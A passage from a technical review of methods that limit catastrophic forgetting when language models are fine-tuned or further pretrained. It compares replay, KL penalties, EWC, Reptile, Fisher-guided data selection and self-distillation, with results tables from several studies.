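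They then applied the same KL penalty to different texts and averaged the results over the three models and two subjects. Forgetting is the mean drop on five general benchmarks, and learning is the rise in the share of new questions answered correctly, both in percentage points:

| Text on which the penalty applied | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 28.1 | 15.2 |
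| Answers in the new training data, as in LwF | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text generated without a request | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The old model's answers to general requests | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Applying the penalty where LwF does helped least, but the comparison is not quite fair because the new answers are so short that the penalty covered only about a tenth as many token positions as in the last two rows. Those two rows used the same number of tokens, so the difference between them comes from the kind of text. The model's own answers to requests protected it best because they show it doing what the benchmarks test, such as following instructions, solving problems and writing code. The replay prompts covered much the same kinds of work as the benchmarks, so abilities outside that range might be less protected.

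Replacing the KL penalty with next-token training on the same model-generated answers raised forgetting only from 2.4 to 3.1 points. Next-token training on the answers that came with the requests raised it to 7.5 points. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the form of the loss.

In the Verilog test, text generated without a request seemed to be enough to limit forgetting. But all three measures of forgetting were multiple-choice tests, and these results suggest that such tests may miss much of the damage to longer answers.

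### Choosing tasks to replay

Nobody can list everything a language model can do, so replay has to protect abilities that it doesn't cover directly. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They gave the frozen model short descriptions of four old tasks (general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday reasoning and yes-or-no reading questions), and the model generated questions and answers for each. They then measured forgetting on four other tests not used in the replay.

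When Qwen3-4B learned to judge the stance of Chinese texts, its average accuracy on these other tests changed as follows:

| | Change on tests outside the replay (points) |
|---|---|
| New task only | −4.3 |
| Replay of one old task | −4.0 |
| Replay of real examples from four old tasks | +0.9 |
| Replay of generated examples from four old tasks | +1.1 |

All four versions gained nearly 28 points on the new task. Replaying one task did little for the others, which fits the earlier advice to replay a varied set of examples when the buffer is small.

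Average accuracy can hide forgetting. In one test on medical questions, 3.56% of the answers to old questions changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. New correct answers can offset lost ones in average forgetting, but not in retention.

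With medical questions as the new task, replaying all four old tasks gave 96.0% retention for the 4-billion-weight model. When the researchers replayed only two, choosing them at random gave 92.9%, while letting the model choose them after it received information about the new task gave 95.7%. This is similar to MIR in that it looks for old abilities that the new task puts at risk, but it relies on the model's judgement instead of a measured loss. With smaller models, the advantage disappeared. The model's choice was no better than a random one at 1.7 billion weights and slightly worse at 0.6 billion.

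Replay also leaves room for fewer new examples when the total is fixed. In an experiment with 256 examples, using 59 for replay reduced the largest drop in score on any outside test from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but also reduced the gain on medical questions from 1.2 to 0.5 points. These are averages of only two runs.

The learning rate had a much larger effect. A 1.7-billion-weight model without replay gained 12.0 points on the stance task and retained 97.0% of its old answers at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. At $3\times10^{-6}$, it gained only 9.7 points and retained only 82.2%. A replay method that looks good at a poorly chosen learning rate may be fixing a problem that a lower rate would avoid.

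### Replay during continued pretraining

Teaching a model a new language takes far more data than the fine-tuning tests above used. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-type models on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. Disk space is cheap compared with training at this scale, so they kept all the old text and limited only the share of each batch drawn from it.

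If a share $\alpha$ of every batch is old text, the model processes $1/(1-\alpha)$ tokens for each token of new text. Replay shares of 25% and 50% therefore require 1.33 and 2 times as much computation as training on the new text alone.

They combined replay with gradient alignment, which encourages gradients from different batches to point in similar directions. Their version follows the 2018 work by Riemer and colleagues on transfer and interference, and uses a simple procedure called Reptile. After every $k$ batches, Reptile moves the weights most of the way back to where they were:

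$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-k} + \epsilon\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-k}).$$

With $k = 500$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the model keeps a tenth of its movement over the last 500 batches. For small steps with learning rate $\beta$, this approximately minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L(B_i) - \beta\sum_{j<i} \nabla L(B_i)\cdot\nabla L(B_j)\Big],$$

where $B_1,\dots,B_k$ are the batches. The second part rewards positive dot products, and so transfer between batches. When old text is in the mix, this should favour updates that suit both old and new languages. Storing one extra copy of the weights and averaging every 500 batches costs almost nothing.

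After German, the average loss over the three languages was as follows (lower is better):

| | Computation per new token | 1 billion weights | 6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Reptile only | about 1 | 2.37 | 1.33 |
| 25% replay | 1.33 | 2.29 | 1.08 |
| 25% replay with Reptile | 1.33 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| 50% replay | 2 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| 50% replay with Reptile | 2 | 1.99 | 0.86 |

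Replay and Reptile each lowered the loss, and they worked best together. The same was true for the smaller of these models when the researchers added Arabic and Japanese. They conclude that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that raising replay from 25% to 50% is not.

It is unclear how much of the gain at 6 billion weights came from preventing forgetting. Abbes and colleagues report that, without replay, the loss on English was 1.90 immediately after the English stage and 2.00 at the end. With 25% replay, it was 1.20 and then 1.30. The loss rose by the same amount in both cases, and the whole advantage of 0.70 was present before training on French began, when there was no older language to replay.

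Replay reduced forgetting in the 1-billion-weight model, whose English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by 0.28 with 25% replay. The drop in loss between the two model sizes is unusually large for a sixfold increase in weights, so the comparison between replay and larger models is less certain than the ranking of methods at a single size.

#### MIR at this scale

None of the language-model studies in this section tested MIR's virtual update. Abbes and colleagues drew old text at random. Sun and colleagues came closest, in a study of code generation that trained on far fewer than 100 billion tokens per task. Cho and colleagues included a related reference condition, which did a complete trial run of fine-tuning and chose the tasks to replay based on the damage it caused.

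MIR's extra computation is one obstacle. With one replayed sequence for every three new ones (25% replay), plain replay takes 12 units of computation, again counting a forward pass as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2. MIR with five candidates per replayed sequence would add 9 units for the virtual update and 10 for scoring, for a total of 31, or 2.6 times as much. That is also more than the 18 units 50% random replay takes for the same three new sequences. A useful test would have to compare MIR and random replay with equal computation.

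### Why weight penalties struggle with facts

Replay competes with EWC directly in one recent study of continued pretraining. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens, mostly or entirely medical text depending on the method. They measured the average change on two medical tests and the average drop on five general ones. The last column leaves out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage:

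| | Medical tests (change) | General tests (drop) | General tests without LAMBADA (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random medical text | +0.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Replay | −2.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Selected medical text | +5.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

On the full set, replay forgot less than EWC but adapted less. Replay's lead in retention comes entirely from LAMBADA, where it scored 4.5 points above the original model. EWC lost slightly less on the other four tests. The difference in medical scores is uncertain because the margins of error were about 2 points on one test and nearly 4 on the other. The study doesn't establish that either method is better, and the researchers did not run EWC on their larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

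The paper's own method, in the last row, uses the Fisher information to choose new documents instead of penalising changes. It favours documents with large and varied gradients, measured once with extra weight on the parameters that matter for old abilities and once with extra weight on the rest. A model trained on 1 billion tokens selected this way learned more and forgot less than one trained with replay on 10 billion. Choosing new data more carefully may therefore reduce how much replay a model needs.

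#### Where training ends up

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to prefer replay for facts. They analyse a model with a single attention layer, which stores facts as scores linking each token in a question to possible answers. With enough training, these scores approach values that depend only on how often tokens and answers occur together in the training text, not on the starting weights. Training on new text alone therefore eventually erases the old facts.

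Replay changes the frequencies themselves. If a share $\alpha$ of the text is new, the model converges towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{new}},$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the answer frequencies for a token in the old and new text. Suppose the name "John" always went with "mathematics" in the old text and always goes with "history" in the new. Without replay, the association with mathematics falls to zero. With 10% replay, it settles at 10%, and the other parts of a person's name can then identify which John the question is about.

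A weight penalty works differently, as a single weight shows. Let the new loss be $\frac h2(\theta-\theta_{\text{new}})^2$ and the penalty $\frac{k\omega}{2}(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})^2$, where $\omega$ is the weight's importance and $k$ the strength of the penalty. Training ends at

$$\theta = \frac{h\,\theta_{\text{new}} + k\omega\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{h + k\omega}.$$

If $\omega$ is close to zero, this is almost exactly $\theta_{\text{new}}$. Wang and colleagues argue that a model keeps what it knows about a token only if all of that token's scores are important, and that some of these scores nearly always have very low importance. The penalty then slows forgetting without changing where training ends.

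Their summary, that regularisation affects only the speed of convergence, is too general. When $k\omega$ is large, regularisation clearly also moves the endpoint, as in the earlier two-weight example of EWC. The argument is about facts spread over many weights, some of them unprotected.

They tested it with invented biographies. Two models learned about 100,000 people and then about 20,000 new ones. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the table shows how often the first token of the answer was right, in per cent, with replayed text making up 10% of the training data where the method uses it:

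| | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2 | 95.4 |
| EWC, three penalty strengths | 12.6 to 23.2 | 93.4 to 95.2 |
| Generated text, standard prompts (LAMOL) | 62.6 | 95.4 |
| Generated text, prompts from the new data (STOC) | 64.7 | 95.5 |
| Real text about half of the old people | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Real text about all of the old people | 94.2 | 95.5 |

EWC did worse than no protection at every strength. It also cut the share of new answers that were fully correct from 65% to between 10% and 40%. The tests stopped training once the model had learned about the new people, so they do not directly show where it would have converged.

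Generated text fell well short of real text here, although the two had worked equally well for Marek and colleagues. This is probably because a sample of generated text can represent web pages in general but still leave out most of 100,000 individual people. The 11-point difference between the two rows with real text supports this explanation, because both used similar amounts of text. STOC, the researchers' own method, is designed to cover more people by prompting the old model with the parts of the new text that receive the most attention. On the smaller Pythia-160M, with replay making up half the data, it reached 55.9% on the people learned earlier, compared with 21.0% for LAMOL.

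The theory covers penalties on weights, not distillation on text that resembles the old data. As shown above, distillation on generated text has the same average gradient as replaying that text, so it should change the endpoint in the same way, even though researchers usually classify distillation as regularisation.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Changing how a model learns a new task can also reduce forgetting, without using old data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight model both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At the same accuracy on the new task, the model kept much more of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning. A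 robot-control model showed the same pattern.

The difference follows from how far each method moves the model's outputs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time and three different right answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Rewarding every right answer equally shifts these probabilities towards 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which keeps their proportions. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to imitate training data that contains only the rarest right answer, the divergence rises to $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.0$ for the same accuracy.

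To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network to answer with any even digit when shown an even digit and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many sets of answers were equally correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. Changes in weights explained at most 58%, even when the measure emphasised the parameters that EWC would protect. In language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

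Reinforcement learning was not essential to reducing forgetting. Supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In language models, the important factor was training on the model's own answers. Training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding another model's wrong answers to supervised training did not help.

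This finding seems to support LwF, which limits how much outputs change on new-task inputs. But when Shi and colleagues tested a penalty like LwF's, it removed only about a quarter of the forgetting. This may be because their penalty compared the old and new models only along the short answers in the training data. The divergence in *RL's Razor* compares the models' whole distributions of answers to new questions, including the long answers that the old model would have given.

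Many tasks come with example answers but no reward. For these, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes an example answer along with the question, while the student's prompt has only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

This works only if the example makes the model better without making it behave very differently. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without an example in its prompt and 100% with one. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the example and 1.26 after ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned three skills in turn, self-distillation kept its performance on the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began.

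Self-distillation did less well at teaching facts in the November 2026 tests by Shi and colleagues. It halved forgetting, from 28.1 to 14.2 points, but also cut learning from 15.2 to 8.5. Replaying the model's own answers to general requests did much better on both measures. Every method ran for only 300 steps, and the researchers did not tune each one fully, so self-distillation might have learned more with longer training.
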